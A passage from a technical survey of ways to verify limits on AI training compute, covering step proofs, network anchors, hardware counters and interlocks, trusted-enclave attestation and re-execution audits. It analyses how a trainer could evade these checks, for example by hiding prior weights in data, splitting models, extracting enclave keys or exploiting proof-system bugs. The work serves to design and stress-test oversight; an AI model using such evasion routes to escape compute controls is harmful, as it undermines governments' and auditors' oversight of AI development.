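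The fine-tuning system by Akgül and colleagues already has this property. If a trainer skips an update or changes the order of two updates, this violates one of the equations and the proof fails. By contrast, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* classes the older spot-checking systems zkMLaaS and VeriML as probabilistic rather than full verification. The pre-training design is also probabilistic.

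The obstacle for pre-training is cost. At about $14,000 per step, proving all 100,000 steps of the paper's example would cost $1.4 billion, fourteen times the training budget. At 25 minutes per step on 16,384 GPUs, the proof would take almost five years. These figures are probably too low, because they assume a batch of 2,048 tokens, and a real step can have 16 million. Each entry in a weight's gradient is a sum over all tokens in the batch, so checking it takes more computation as the batch grows, unless the auditor also samples parts of the batch.

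Even if every step were proved, the checker would still only sample within each step, recalculating 4,605 entries per matrix product. The recursion would also add its own overhead and security losses. If the search for protocols with less overhead fails, Wang, one of the designers, expects at least to map the trade-off between overhead and robustness, and possibly to prove that some combinations are impossible, according to Manifund.

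### Hardware faults and lost records

The same sampling odds apply to honest errors, such as silent hardware faults. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 of these in a large run, assuming one fault per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. An audit makes many checks, so it may well select a step with a fault. When the trainer repeats that step for the auditor, the fault does not recur. Unless rounding hides the difference, the new numbers do not match the recorded roots, and the honest trainer cannot answer the auditor.

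If 1,000 of 100,000 steps contain a fault, a sample of 1,000 steps has a 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ probability of missing all of them, the same as if a trainer had cheated in 1% of the steps. With only 100 faulty steps, the sample still has a 63% chance of including at least one. Recomputing from saved states makes this worse, because after a fault the repeated run differs from the recorded one until the next saved state.

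A workable protocol would have to tolerate some mismatches. The designers admit that a sophisticated trainer could then pass off deliberate changes as faults, since a single flipped bit looks the same either way. They suggest using statistical tests to distinguish the two, because real faults should occur at random times and alongside known causes such as failing memory or overheating, while deliberate changes would show some structure. Designing these tests would first require measuring how current chips fail. Large amounts of undeclared compute would be easier to distinguish from faults, because they would change nearly every number in every step, which no realistic fault rate would do.

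Lost records cause similar trouble, because a frozen chain does not prove that the trainer still has the data behind the roots. To recompute an old step, the trainer needs the weights, the optimiser state, the position in the data, the state of every random-number generator and the exact software versions. If it can no longer reproduce 0.1% of the steps, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, in which case the auditor rejects the run.

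### The anchor's key and its blind spots

Because the trainer also holds the anchor's secret key, a valid hash alone does not show that the anchor produced it. The auditor has to receive the hash directly from the device or over a connection that proves where it came from.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say their security analysis leaves several problems with the anchor open: tampering with the device, collusion between it and the trainer, key changes during the run, information leaking through side channels, and trust in the vendor. Moving the key into a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can prove which software it is running, would make the key harder to misuse, but the parties would again have to trust a chipmaker. Collusion on the auditor's side would be just as damaging, because someone could tell the trainer the seed in advance. Replacing the seed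 with a public source of randomness would remove that risk.

The anchor also cannot monitor traffic among the GPUs inside one server. A single server is too slow to hide a large run, because eight H100s at 40% of peak speed would need about 100 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOPs. But the auditor loses independent evidence of how the results within each layer were computed. The designers would like the GPUs to hash this traffic, but Nvidia's current confidential-computing feature provides neither the interface nor the speed this requires.

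### Recent attacks on the underlying cryptography

The soundness bound assumes that the hash functions and the zkVM's proof system are secure. Results from 2025 and 2026 weaken one common assumption about such proof systems and have exposed serious mistakes in zkVM software.

The designers use the zkVM RISC Zero as their reference. Its proofs rely on FRI, a procedure that uses random queries to check that a committed table of numbers has the right algebraic structure. The number of queries needed depends on how much a false table must differ from every valid one. Many developers used fewer queries on the strength of an optimistic conjecture about this difference. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) proves that conjecture false, along with related ones behind newer versions of FRI. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* lists two other papers that disprove it.

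This does not make FRI insecure, because mathematicians have proved a weaker bound. Under that bound, each query contributes roughly half as much security as the conjecture implied, so a cautious developer would use about twice as many queries, which makes the proofs longer. Brave New Coin's *Ethereum shifts focus from speed to security with new 2026 deadline* reports that the effective security of several systems for proving Ethereum transactions fell after the conjectures failed. The range between the proven and disproved ones is still unresolved. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys the open questions and was updated in July with new concrete estimates of attacks.

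An attestation needs strong proofs even though its sampling odds are only 1 in 23,000. The trainer gets one chance with the sample, because it cannot change the record after the auditor reveals the seed. But it can try to forge a proof as often as it likes on its own computers, because the Fiat–Shamir method lets the prover derive the random questions by hashing everything it has sent so far, instead of waiting for the auditor to send them. If the software leaves something out of that hash, the prover can change the missing part after it knows the questions. *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the security firm OtterSec found this kind of mistake in six zkVMs in March 2026.

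Another kind of mistake occurs in the code around the proof system. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a critical bug that their AI auditor found in a library for the zkVM OpenVM. The library accepted a hint from the prover without checking it properly, so a dishonest prover could forge a certain type of equation. OpenVM's developers have fixed the bug. The attestation checker doesn't need that library, but it also uses unproven hints, so it could contain the same kind of mistake.

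Poseidon, the hash function in the trainer's Merkle trees, has remained secure so far. In August 2026 Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, announced that the foundation was dropping Poseidon from its plans for Ethereum's base layer. Ivezic explains that it did so because newer proof systems can handle ordinary hash functions fast enough, not because anyone had broken the recommended versions. *Top Gun* (Sanso and Vitto, 2026) presents a new method of attack but also concludes that the recommended versions remain secure.

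Jo (2026), in *Midpoint Reset*, found two inputs with the same hash for a version of Poseidon with all its rounds. The attack works only if the attacker can choose one part of the function, its linear layer, after the other constants are fixed. The parties to an attestation should therefore agree on a standard version and never let the trainer supply its own. If a trainer had a collision in the standard version, it could open one root to two different values. The faster Poseidon2, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues name as a possible replacement, now looks like a poor choice because the Ethereum Foundation's research programme found problems in it that may require extra rounds.

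The design could also switch to SHA-256. By the designers' figures, Merkle openings make up about 0.02% of the proof for a layer, and SHA-256 would multiply that share by about a hundred, adding 2% to the total. The real increase would be larger, because these figures seem to leave out the work of hashing the long rows of numbers that the checker opens.

The latest warning came on 6 December 2026, when the Ethereum Foundation announced that today's computers can attack the cryptography in privacy apps such as Tornado Cash, according to *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026). Tornado Cash uses Groth16, a type of very short proof that depends on an elliptic curve. The attestation design's main proofs depend on hashes, not on that curve, but the designers mention Groth16 as an optional outer layer around the final proof. If an implementation used it with the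 same curve, an auditor could accept forged certificates.

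## Counting and limiting compute in hardware

An auditor who relies on proofs and the network anchor can detect undeclared operations only from the traces they leave in the committed numbers or the traffic. A device beside the chip could count the operations directly. It could also stop the chip at the limit, which matters most when the trainer is willing to be caught exceeding it.

Counting also does not require reproducing a step bit for bit, because differences in rounding do not change the number of operations. The count includes work that never appears in the hash chain, such as extra steps or a second run on the same machines.

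*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares three ways to build such a counter. The cheapest uses the performance counters already in Nvidia's H100, but these are meant for debugging, and firmware can access them. The second spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each holding an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. At 40,000 transistors per block, they would take up 0.5% of an H100, but no single barrier would protect them all. The third is a separate processor sealed in with the chip.

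### The guarantee processor and the interlock

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research funder ARIA, describes this last option, called FlexHEG. Each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a small open-source computer, the guarantee processor, which checks how the trainer uses the chip.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how such hardware could be engineered. In its more robust version, all data entering or leaving the enclosure passes through a component called the interlock. The interlock encrypts outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it, and authenticates the data so that nobody can alter it on the way.

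The interlock needs a count of the FLOPs its own chip has performed. Petrie and Aarne assume it can get this count from performance counters, the programs the chip executes, or power consumption. This is a large assumption, because their protocol only combines the counts from many chips, so a false local count would make the total false too.

The interlock's position affects how much data it must handle and how much work it can check. Inside the chip package, it would have to keep up with memory traffic of about 3 terabytes per second on an H100. An interlock on the network card would handle only about 128 gigabytes per second, and other manufacturers can supply the card, so Petrie and Aarne consider it the most promising part for outside developers to modify. But a network card handles only the traffic between servers, as the network anchor does. To check work inside the server, it would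 have to read the GPU's memory over an internal connection, and a sophisticated trainer might fake those readings. The claim that hardware covers all work on the device is therefore better supported for a counter built into the chip than for an interlock on the network card, which could arrive soonest.

### A receipt through three chips

The chips in a cluster exchange results constantly, so the compute behind a final model is spread over all of them. Each interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced its data:

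1. The trainer switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory. The interlock creates a new session number and sets its own count to zero.
2. When a chip sends data, its interlock attaches the whole log.
3. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log. For chips already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Suppose chip A draws random initial weights, and chips A, B and C then train them together. The numbers are small to keep the sums readable.

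| What happens | Log afterwards | Total FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| A draws the weights and performs 2,000 FLOPs | A: 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B receives A's result and performs 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A receives B's result and performs 2,000 more | A: 4,000, B: 1,000 | 5,000 |
| B performs another 1,000 on the data it has | A: 2,000, B: 2,000 | 4,000 |
| C receives both results and performs 500 | A: 4,000, B: 2,000, C: 500 | 6,500 |

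The three chips performed 4,000, 2,000 and 500 FLOPs, so the final total is right. If each chip kept only one number and added every incoming total to it, A would count its first 2,000 FLOPs again when they came back from B. By the end, C would report 11,500.

C's interlock exports the finished model with a signed certificate that contains the log. The guarantee processor can reduce the certificate to a statement that training took fewer than 10,000 FLOPs, so the auditor does not learn the exact total or how the trainer divided the work.

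Unlike the genesis proof, the receipt also shows where the initial weights came from. Weights from earlier training would have entered the cluster as outside data and been logged separately.

Each log entry takes 28 bytes, so a log for the 16,384 GPUs that trained Llama 3.1 405B would take less than half a megabyte. A chip can keep calculating while it sends a long message, which would make the attached count too low. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for this work to the count in advance and halts the message if the chip exceeds the allowance.

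If every chip in a data centre has such a device, the trainer can account for all of the site's compute. The receipts for all jobs and the verified idle time must add up to the site's capacity, so the trainer cannot hide a run on those chips.

### What the hardware count includes

The log records everything a chip has done since it was switched on, whether or not the work improved the model. If a trainer repeats the forward pass to save memory, a hardware limit of 10²⁵ operations would stop the run when the count calculated from the model, which omits the repeated passes, was only 7.5 × 10²⁴. Evaluations on the same chips would also count toward the limit unless the trainer restarted the chips afterwards. The EU lets providers exclude both repeated passes and evaluations, so a trainer could stay within the legal limit and still hit the hardware one.

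The hardware count can also be too low. Petrie and Aarne note that it may miss compute used for results that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic training text, while the EU count can include that compute.

### Earlier work disguised as data

Training needs data from outside the cluster, and a trainer could hide the results of an earlier run in that data. For example, the trainer might train up to the limit, export the weights, and load them into a "new" run as part of the dataset.

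Petrie and Aarne suggest that the interlock hash all incoming data and record its size. An auditor could then inspect samples of the data and confirm that people wrote them. However, model weights hidden in the data might be only a small part of it. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus take up 132 gigabytes, while its 15 trillion training tokens would take up 60 terabytes at four bytes each. The weights would therefore make up about 0.2% of the dataset, and the auditor would need roughly 2,100 random samples for a 99% chance that at least one contained weights. The auditor would also have to recognise them, which is hard if the trainer has encoded them as plausible text.

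As an alternative, Petrie and Aarne propose a delay, in which the interlock accepts data only if its hash appeared in a public record some months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOPs per run and a three-month delay, they calculate that reaching 10²⁷ in a series of runs would take at least 30 months. For runs in parallel, they think a delay of a few seconds may be enough, because chips working on one model have to exchange results constantly. But the months-long delay would also hold up honest trainers who want to use recent text.

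A trainer could also divide a system into several models that hardly communicate, and keep each under the limit. The devices could not easily detect that they were training parts of one system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single model trained with all the compute, so they would set the limit lower to allow for this kind of splitting.

### Loading a limit and enforcing it

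The "binding commitment" that Petrie and colleagues describe is the nearest equivalent of an ex-ante claim. The owner puts its chips under a rule, such as "no training run above 10²⁵ FLOPs before 2028", and cannot remove it for a fixed period. The devices can prove to other parties that the rule is in force.

The guarantee processor then blocks any operation that would produce a result above the limit, including one that combines two results that are each below it. With a limit of 5,500 FLOPs in the three-chip example, A and B could finish their work, with totals of 5,000 and 4,000, but C could not combine their results, because together they took 6,000. In an ordinary large run the machines combine their gradients at every step, so the chips would stop within about one step of the limit.

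The design also allows updates, but the guarantee processor accepts a new rule only if an agreed number of parties sign it, such as five out of seven states. Changing a numerical setting within an agreed range could require fewer signatures than replacing the software. A trainer that needed more compute would have to persuade enough other parties to sign before using the extra compute.

A tighter rule is harder to impose, because the owner can choose not to install it. The owner can also block a remote "stop" signal. Petrie and Aarne therefore describe licences that expire, perhaps every three months. A chip without a current licence stops working, and the licence specifies the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run. The owner can deliver licences by hand to a data centre with no internet connection.

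All this works only if the owner cannot remove the guarantee processor. To verify past use, inspectors only need to be able to tell whether somebody opened the enclosure. To enforce a limit on future use, tampering has to destroy the chip before the attacker can disable the rule. Petrie and Aarne suggest capacitors that send a destructive voltage through the chip, tiny one-time switches throughout the circuit, or a reactive material that burns the chip.

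They also judge that states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, although the effort required per device is hard to estimate. That effort matters because a state would have to open many enclosures. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOPs in 100 days takes about 2,900 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. If opening each enclosure took weeks of expert work, the limit would hold for some time, but it would fail if a state had an easy method that worked on every device.

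States may also refuse to install a mechanism that lets others switch off their chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules easily gains power over the chips' owners. For early versions, they lean towards verification without forced updates, perhaps with binding commitments. Such a system could still prevent a breach, but only while the trainer's own commitment lasted. The parties could agree to renew well before the expiry date, so that a failure to renew would serve as a warning.

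### Attestation with existing chips

Trainers can already buy chips that produce a weaker kind of evidence. An H100 can work inside a trusted execution environment, whose hardware signs a statement of what it ran. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a working system from one H100 and an Intel server processor. When training ends, the Intel processor signs a record with hashes of

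- the model architecture
- the training configuration
- the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens
- the training data
- the finished model

The record also identifies the software that ran and includes the GPU's own signed evidence about its firmware and settings.

Large datasets do not fit into protected memory, so the machine's owner could change a document on disk after the system had hashed it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each document, along with its position in the dataset, when the training program reads it. Because training reads documents in random order, the system multiplies the hashes modulo a large prime. The product does not depend on the reading order, but it changes if the owner replaces a document or moves it within the dataset.

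Chantasantitam and colleagues tested training on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. Measurement and signing took 5.6% of the total time with the data on disk and 0.014% with the data in protected memory. Signing alone took about a second. For comparison, they cite about 15 minutes to verify a single training iteration of an image model with zero-knowledge proofs. Hashing a document takes about 2.4 milliseconds regardless of the model, so its share of the time should fall as models grow. These figures exclude the overhead of the trusted environment itself, because the baseline runs used it too.

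The signed record covers much of what a genesis commitment covers, but it is produced after training and contains no limits. A trainer could fill both gaps by publishing hashes of the architecture, configuration and data before training. The final signature would then show whether the run matched them. If the configuration fixes the batch size and the number of steps, it also fixes the total FLOPs, as counted from the model. To keep the configuration private, the trainer could add a small program inside the protected environment that calculates the total and reports only whether the total is below the limit.

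PAL\*M (Chantasantitam et al.) does not yet work for a frontier run, because it leaves training across many machines to future work. Extending it would mean combining signed records from thousands of GPUs and deciding what to do when some machines are compromised.

### Broken enclaves and trust in vendors

A genesis commitment relies on a hash function, while a PAL\*M record relies on a signing key protected by Intel's hardware. Anyone who extracted such a key could sign records of runs that never happened, and an auditor could not tell them from genuine ones. Chantasantitam and colleagues warn that attackers can learn keys through side channels such as timing or power consumption. Their security claims exclude side channels and physical attacks, including devices on the memory connections and swapped GPUs. This omission is serious here because a trainer that owns its data centre has months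 of unsupervised access to the machines.

Petrie and Aarne also report that researchers sometimes find significant flaws in trusted execution environments that an attacker can exploit without opening the chip. They think these environments may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major attack on them, but are probably not secure against a sophisticated trainer with unrestricted access.

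Even if nobody breaks the hardware, the auditor has to trust its makers. To check a PAL\*M record, the auditor needs reference values from Intel and Nvidia. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard this dependence on a few firms as a basic obstacle to international use, although their own interim network anchor has the same weakness.

FlexHEG proposes making the guarantee processor open and simple enough for rivals to inspect. Rivals could scan randomly chosen finished chips and compare them with the published design. They could also install three processors from different manufacturers and accept the majority result. These measures would make the guarantee processor more trustworthy, but the GPU beside it would still be proprietary, and the local FLOP count may come from the GPU's counters.

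The guarantee processor could avoid relying on those counters by recalculating a random portion of the GPU's results. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip for such checks. But it would then have to match the GPU's rounding or tolerate small differences. The hardware approach therefore avoids the problem of repeatable arithmetic only if the auditor trusts the local counter.

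### How long new hardware would take

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also object to how long new verification chips would take, which they estimate at six to ten years without a breakdown by stage. They expect FlexHEG to take even longer because states would have to agree on the open design. Petrie and Aarne published more optimistic estimates 14 months earlier.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Years |
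|---|---|---|
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Custom verification chips, installed across clusters | 6–10 |
| Ansari | On-chip counting: 1.5–4 years of development, then 4 of rollout | 5.5–8 |
| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG built into new chips, until older chips are no longer useful at the frontier | 3.7–7.9 |
| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG by retrofit or firmware update, if integration is easy | 2–4 |
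| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Deployable proof of concept for zero-knowledge attestation | about 3 |

Ansari takes the figure from an earlier study that Aarne co-wrote, so it does not independently support the FlexHEG estimates. For counters built into new chips, the ranges overlap a good deal. The larger disagreement is about retrofits and depends on whether engineers can add a trustworthy device to existing servers without the chipmaker's help. Petrie and Aarne call ease of integration their main uncertainty.

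The comparison by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also favours their own scheme, because it sets three years to a proof of concept against six to ten years to installed hardware. A full version of their scheme would need the open network anchor as well. The six-to-ten-year estimate doesn't fit trusted execution environments, which they include in the same objection, because vendors already sell them and PAL\*M runs on them.

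In April 2026 Ansari still rated on-chip counting as needing research and development, citing a lack of functional prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention an earlier FlexHEG prototype that measures power at high resolution, which could help check a FLOP count but does not enforce a limit. They estimate that building a working version would cost between $10 million and $100 million.

Ansari adds that developing the counters is urgent. A few companies now make nearly all advanced AI chips, so a small number of agreements could put a counter in most of them. If manufacturing spreads to more countries before the counters are ready, a trainer that wants to avoid a limit could buy chips without counters.

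## Recording a run and re-running samples of it

An auditor can also recalculate parts of a run on ordinary computers, without a special processor beside each chip or a zero-knowledge proof. The trainer keeps a record of the run and gives the auditor hashes of it. Later the auditor picks random samples of the run, and a computer that both sides accept re-runs them and compares the results with the hashes.

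In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya argues that recording a run and re-running samples of it is the best plan for an agreement between rival states. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B", to adopt if they become the better choice. MIRI researchers also proposed the ban on large runs.

### Cheaper checks and later questions

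The simplest argument for re-execution is that it takes less time and money than proving the computation. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which needed 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a forward pass over 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. The pass itself takes about 5.3 × 10¹³ FLOPs, or a third of a second at half the chip's peak speed, so proving it took more than 2,000 times as long as running it. In the example by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a complete step costs about $14,000 to prove but only $1,000 to run, so re-running 1,000 steps would cost about $1 million, or 1% of the training budget.

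Re-execution also works better with new methods. The checking computer can run the trainer's own code, including new kinds of layer or optimiser, whereas the zkVM checker rejects any operation outside its fixed set.

Auditors can also use old records to answer new questions. An auditor who received hashes in March can ask for the data behind them in November and examine it with software that did not exist in March. A trainer who wants to cheat has to guess what that software will look for. Shavit adds that inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. For a compute limit, the parties could recount a finished run under a different rule, such as one that counts repeated forward passes. A trainer could also answer such questions with zero-knowledge proofs, but someone would first have to write a checker for each question, and the trainer would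 have to pay to generate the proofs.

This freedom has limits. The trainer has to keep the data, or be able to reproduce it, for as long as the auditor may ask for it. In Cankaya's design, the trainer also relies on the checking computers to release only what was agreed, so the trainer would have to approve any new kind of answer and could refuse an unwelcome one.

### Transcripts, snapshots and seeds

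Shavit worked out the first detailed version for large training runs in 2023. In this version, the trainer's transcript has to account for snapshots of the weights in each chip's memory. The chip's firmware takes and hashes these snapshots about once every ten days, at random times so that the trainer can't swap in false weights just before a snapshot.

Inspectors then visit a sample of the chips, collect the hashes and ask for the matching transcripts. Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days of its end, for an owner of 100,000 H100s and a threshold of about 10²⁵ FLOPs. He assumes a run of at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot from the first 10²⁵ FLOPs could also come from a legal run. Inspectors would have to use a lower threshold and visit more chips to catch a trainer before it passes the limit.

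A prior commitment would make the early snapshots more useful. Shavit suggests that the trainer commit to its settings and data batches at the start, with the chip's firmware logging the hash. If an inspector found a snapshot from the first week, the committed plan would show how much compute the trainer planned to use for the whole run. Shavit proposed the commitment for a different reason, to stop the trainer from inventing a transcript afterwards to fit a snapshot. The commitment does not extend easily to reinforcement learning.

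The trainer would also have to draw its initial weights from a public random-number generator with a short seed. Anyone with the seed can recreate those weights, so the trainer cannot report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the previous one ended. At least for runs that start from scratch, the rule would also establish the origin of W₀, which the genesis proof leaves open.

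Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed the checks further later that year. They derive the seed from the dataset itself:

seed = H( H(d₁) ∥ H(d₂) ∥ … ∥ H(dₙ) ∥ r )

Here d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number the trainer chooses so it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. If the trainer later changes one letter in a document, the formula gives a different seed and an unrelated order, which no longer fits the saved checkpoints. The trainer therefore has to settle the dataset before the first step, but does not have to publish anything then.

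To avoid re-running much of the training, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly predicts its recent training examples better than other text. If the trainer says it used certain documents between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should predict those documents unusually well. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% of the training compute. In experiments with GPT-2, the test detected trainers who had skipped part of their declared data.

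It does not work in the other direction, because an auditor cannot test for documents it does not know about. The auditor can notice when a trainer adds a lot of undeclared data, because the weights move further than expected, but modest additions in a few segments go undetected. This matters for a compute limit because, as Choi and colleagues note, the compute follows from the size of the dataset, so a trainer who leaves out data also under-reports compute.

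Both proposals build on proof of learning, an older idea in which a checker reruns short segments of training between saved checkpoints. Researchers broke its early versions with forged records.

### Taps and a sealed room

Cankaya starts from network traffic instead of snapshots on the chip. The draft follows a single chatbot request through the system:

1. A tap copies the traffic on the link that connects a group of servers to the outside. It hashes the packets in groups, without knowing what they contain, and sends the hashes to both sides.
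2. The trainer stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each range of hashes contains.
3. The auditor picks some hashes at random and sends its choice into a sealed room in the trainer's data centre over a one-way link.
4. The trainer supplies the data behind those hashes. At least three separate computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, compare the data with the hashes and run the computation again.
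5. If the three computers agree, their verdict leaves the room and both sides see it. By default it contains little more than the hashes that passed.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The GPUs that repeat the work may be ordinary commercial ones, because a small trusted computer gives them the inputs but withholds the trainer's claimed result, so a manipulated GPU could not fake a match. Before a message reaches the auditor, the trainer's equipment converts it from light to an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the light. A glass splitter sends a copy back to the auditor's computer, which can confirm that the trainer has not altered the message. The only parts both sides must inspect are simple optical ones. The setup also needs guards, cameras and shielding, because a hidden cable or radio link would bypass the taps.

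Training is harder to cover than chatbot requests because the heavy traffic runs between the servers, and a tap at the edge of a small group of servers would be in the path of that traffic. The auditor would need a perimeter around the whole training cluster or taps that can sample the fast internal links. Cankaya leaves open whether such taps are practical, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do for their network anchor.

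The room could be fairly small. One step of the 405-billion-parameter model takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which 128 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would perform in 13 minutes. They could re-run 1,000 steps in about nine days, not counting the time to load saved states or any slowdown from reproducing the original rounding exactly. Each of the three parties would need a cluster of that size.

Cankaya does not propose a compute limit and considers total FLOPs too coarse a figure to verify on its own. The parties could still add a limit by stating the maximum in their agreement. The manifest would list every training step, and the computers in the room would check a sample of the steps and add up the total compute. The auditor would also need to compare the declared work with what the machines could have done in the same time, to find steps missing from the manifest. Cankaya calls this resource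 accounting and leaves the method to other researchers, who have not yet published it.

### A cheater who must never be caught

A system built from taps, guards and random samples will have weaknesses, and a state could look for them on a replica of the equipment in its own laboratory. Cankaya argues that the system can still work, because a state that wants to remain in the agreement has to hide every attempt. This is the covert adversary whom Shavit also assumes. Cankaya takes the idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell and states it as a condition. Cheating does not pay if

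chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

A covert attacker has to evade detection every time, whereas an attacker who does not mind discovery can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. If monthly audits each have a 10% chance of exposing a hidden training programme, and the chances are independent, the programme has a 72% chance of exposure within a year. The defender can also combine several imperfect checks, since the attacker has to pass all of them each time.

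The risk of discovery also protects the trainer. An auditor who tried to smuggle secrets out of the sealed room would want to avoid being caught, and the trainer receives a copy of everything that leaves.

The argument depends on both terms on the left of the condition. A detection rate of 99% deters nobody if the other parties would do nothing about a violation. The penalty for being caught also shrinks if the cheater can blame a malfunction. Silent hardware faults cause the same problem for step proofs. But if the auditor treated every mismatch as a violation, false alarms would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the parties to measure ordinary faults before deployment and to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that always ends in a finding of error or malice. The draft does not specify these investigations. For a compute limit, they might begin with more samples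 from the same week and end with a full recount.

### Publishing the whole task before the run

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, put a price on being caught. They consider a company that hires a cloud provider to fine-tune a model and wants to know whether the provider did the work. Before the provider starts, the company publishes the complete task:

- the initial model and the dataset, with their Merkle roots on a blockchain
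- the training policy, which includes the optimiser, loss function and batch size
- the random seeds, data order and learning rates
- the number of steps

The provider saves the training state at regular intervals and commits to all the saved states. After that, a random draw selects the intervals that a committee will re-run. The provider pays a deposit, which it loses if any selected interval fails.

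The committee's GPUs may differ from the provider's, so the results will not match exactly. Su and colleagues first measured how much gradients differ between honest runs on ten kinds of GPU, and accept differences of up to three times the measured range. In tests on language, image and diffusion models, all the attacks they tried failed, including one that adjusted itself to stay just inside the accepted range. When they applied an accepted range from one dataset to a different one, the check wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest intervals.

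They then calculated the extra compute and the deposit needed to audit a million-step run that trained 25 million parameters of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. With a saved state every 2,000 steps and a five-member committee re-running 5% of the intervals, verification added 14.3% to the compute, and the required deposit was $493. If the committee re-ran only 1% of the intervals, the provider would have to deposit $2,436, because a cheater who is less likely to be caught must have more to lose. The method suits a cloud provider motivated by money, but no deposit would deter a state that expects a military advantage from cheating.

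Of the three main designs from 2026, *OVIG* comes closest to a compute limit set in advance. The number of steps is public before the run, and together with the model and batch size it determines the total FLOPs. An extra step inside an interval would change the state at the end of that interval, which the committee would notice if it re-ran the interval. But the company sets the number of steps, not the provider. The attacks tested are also mostly attempts to do less work than promised or to corrupt the result, whereas a trainer under a compute limit would want to do more work. Such a trainer could finish the declared run honestly, copy the final weights and continue training in private.

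The auditor has to trust that most of the committee is honest and that whoever measured the accepted range was honest too. The model, data and training policy are public from the start, so there is no secrecy.

In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) use a similar procedure for fine-tuning, but with exact repetition. They achieved this for 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The two sides sign the settings and the root of the dataset before the run, but the number of steps appears only in the record the provider seals afterwards. Including that number in the signed settings would make it a limit.

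Their main question is which steps to re-run. The provider reports the loss and the size of the weight change at every step, and the auditor samples more heavily where these values look unusual. In two cases where the provider had used a wrong learning rate, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% compared with uniform sampling that had the same chance of selecting a bad step. For skipped updates, which rarely stood out in the reports, the audit took 38% longer. A trainer hiding extra compute could also invent smooth values to report, so uniform sampling seems safer for enforcing a limit.

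All these schemes need saved states, which take up a lot of storage for a large model. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking scientific training runs, reduces the storage needed by drawing the sample after each pass through the data, so that the trainer can keep the selected segments and delete the rest. The same schedule would give a treaty partner some warning during a run, provided the auditor re-ran the segments promptly.

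### Sketching every update

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma avoid almost all long-term storage by re-running sampled steps immediately after they happen. A program on the trainer's machine records every update in a signed hash chain. After each update, a pseudorandom draw decides whether to check it, with a probability of about 1%. If so, the program restores the state from just before the update, runs the committed update function again and compares the results.

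The record also contains a sketch of the weights before and after every update. To make one, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the product. Suppose the sketch reduces a row of 4,096 weights to 41 numbers. Liu and Sharma prove that a trainer then cannot change 41 or fewer weights in the row without changing at least one of those numbers. The sketch after one update must also match the sketch before the next, which makes it hard to insert an unrecorded step between them.

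An extra training step hidden inside a recorded update would normally alter the optimiser's averages, which the program compares in full whenever it re-runs an update. Each update has a 1% chance of being re-run, so hiding extra steps in 459 updates, less than 0.2% of a 257,000-step run, would carry a 99% chance of detection. The guarantee is much weaker against small changes to the weights that leave both the sketch and the optimiser state intact, but such changes could plant a backdoor, not hide a large amount of compute.

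Liu and Sharma tested the system on models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At 2 billion parameters, on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Nobody has measured the overhead on frontier training runs. If the time overhead stayed at 19%, it would add about $19 million to a $100 million run, which is more than the $14 million for proving 1,000 complete steps. Recording every update in this way could therefore be expensive, even though re-execution is cheap.

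The first entry in the chain binds the initial weights, the optimiser state and a hash of the update function. It contains no maximum number of steps, but adding one would be easy. The auditor can read the chain during training and would therefore see the first entry over the limit as soon as it arrived. For a FLOP limit, the recording program would also have to count the operations in the compiled update function.

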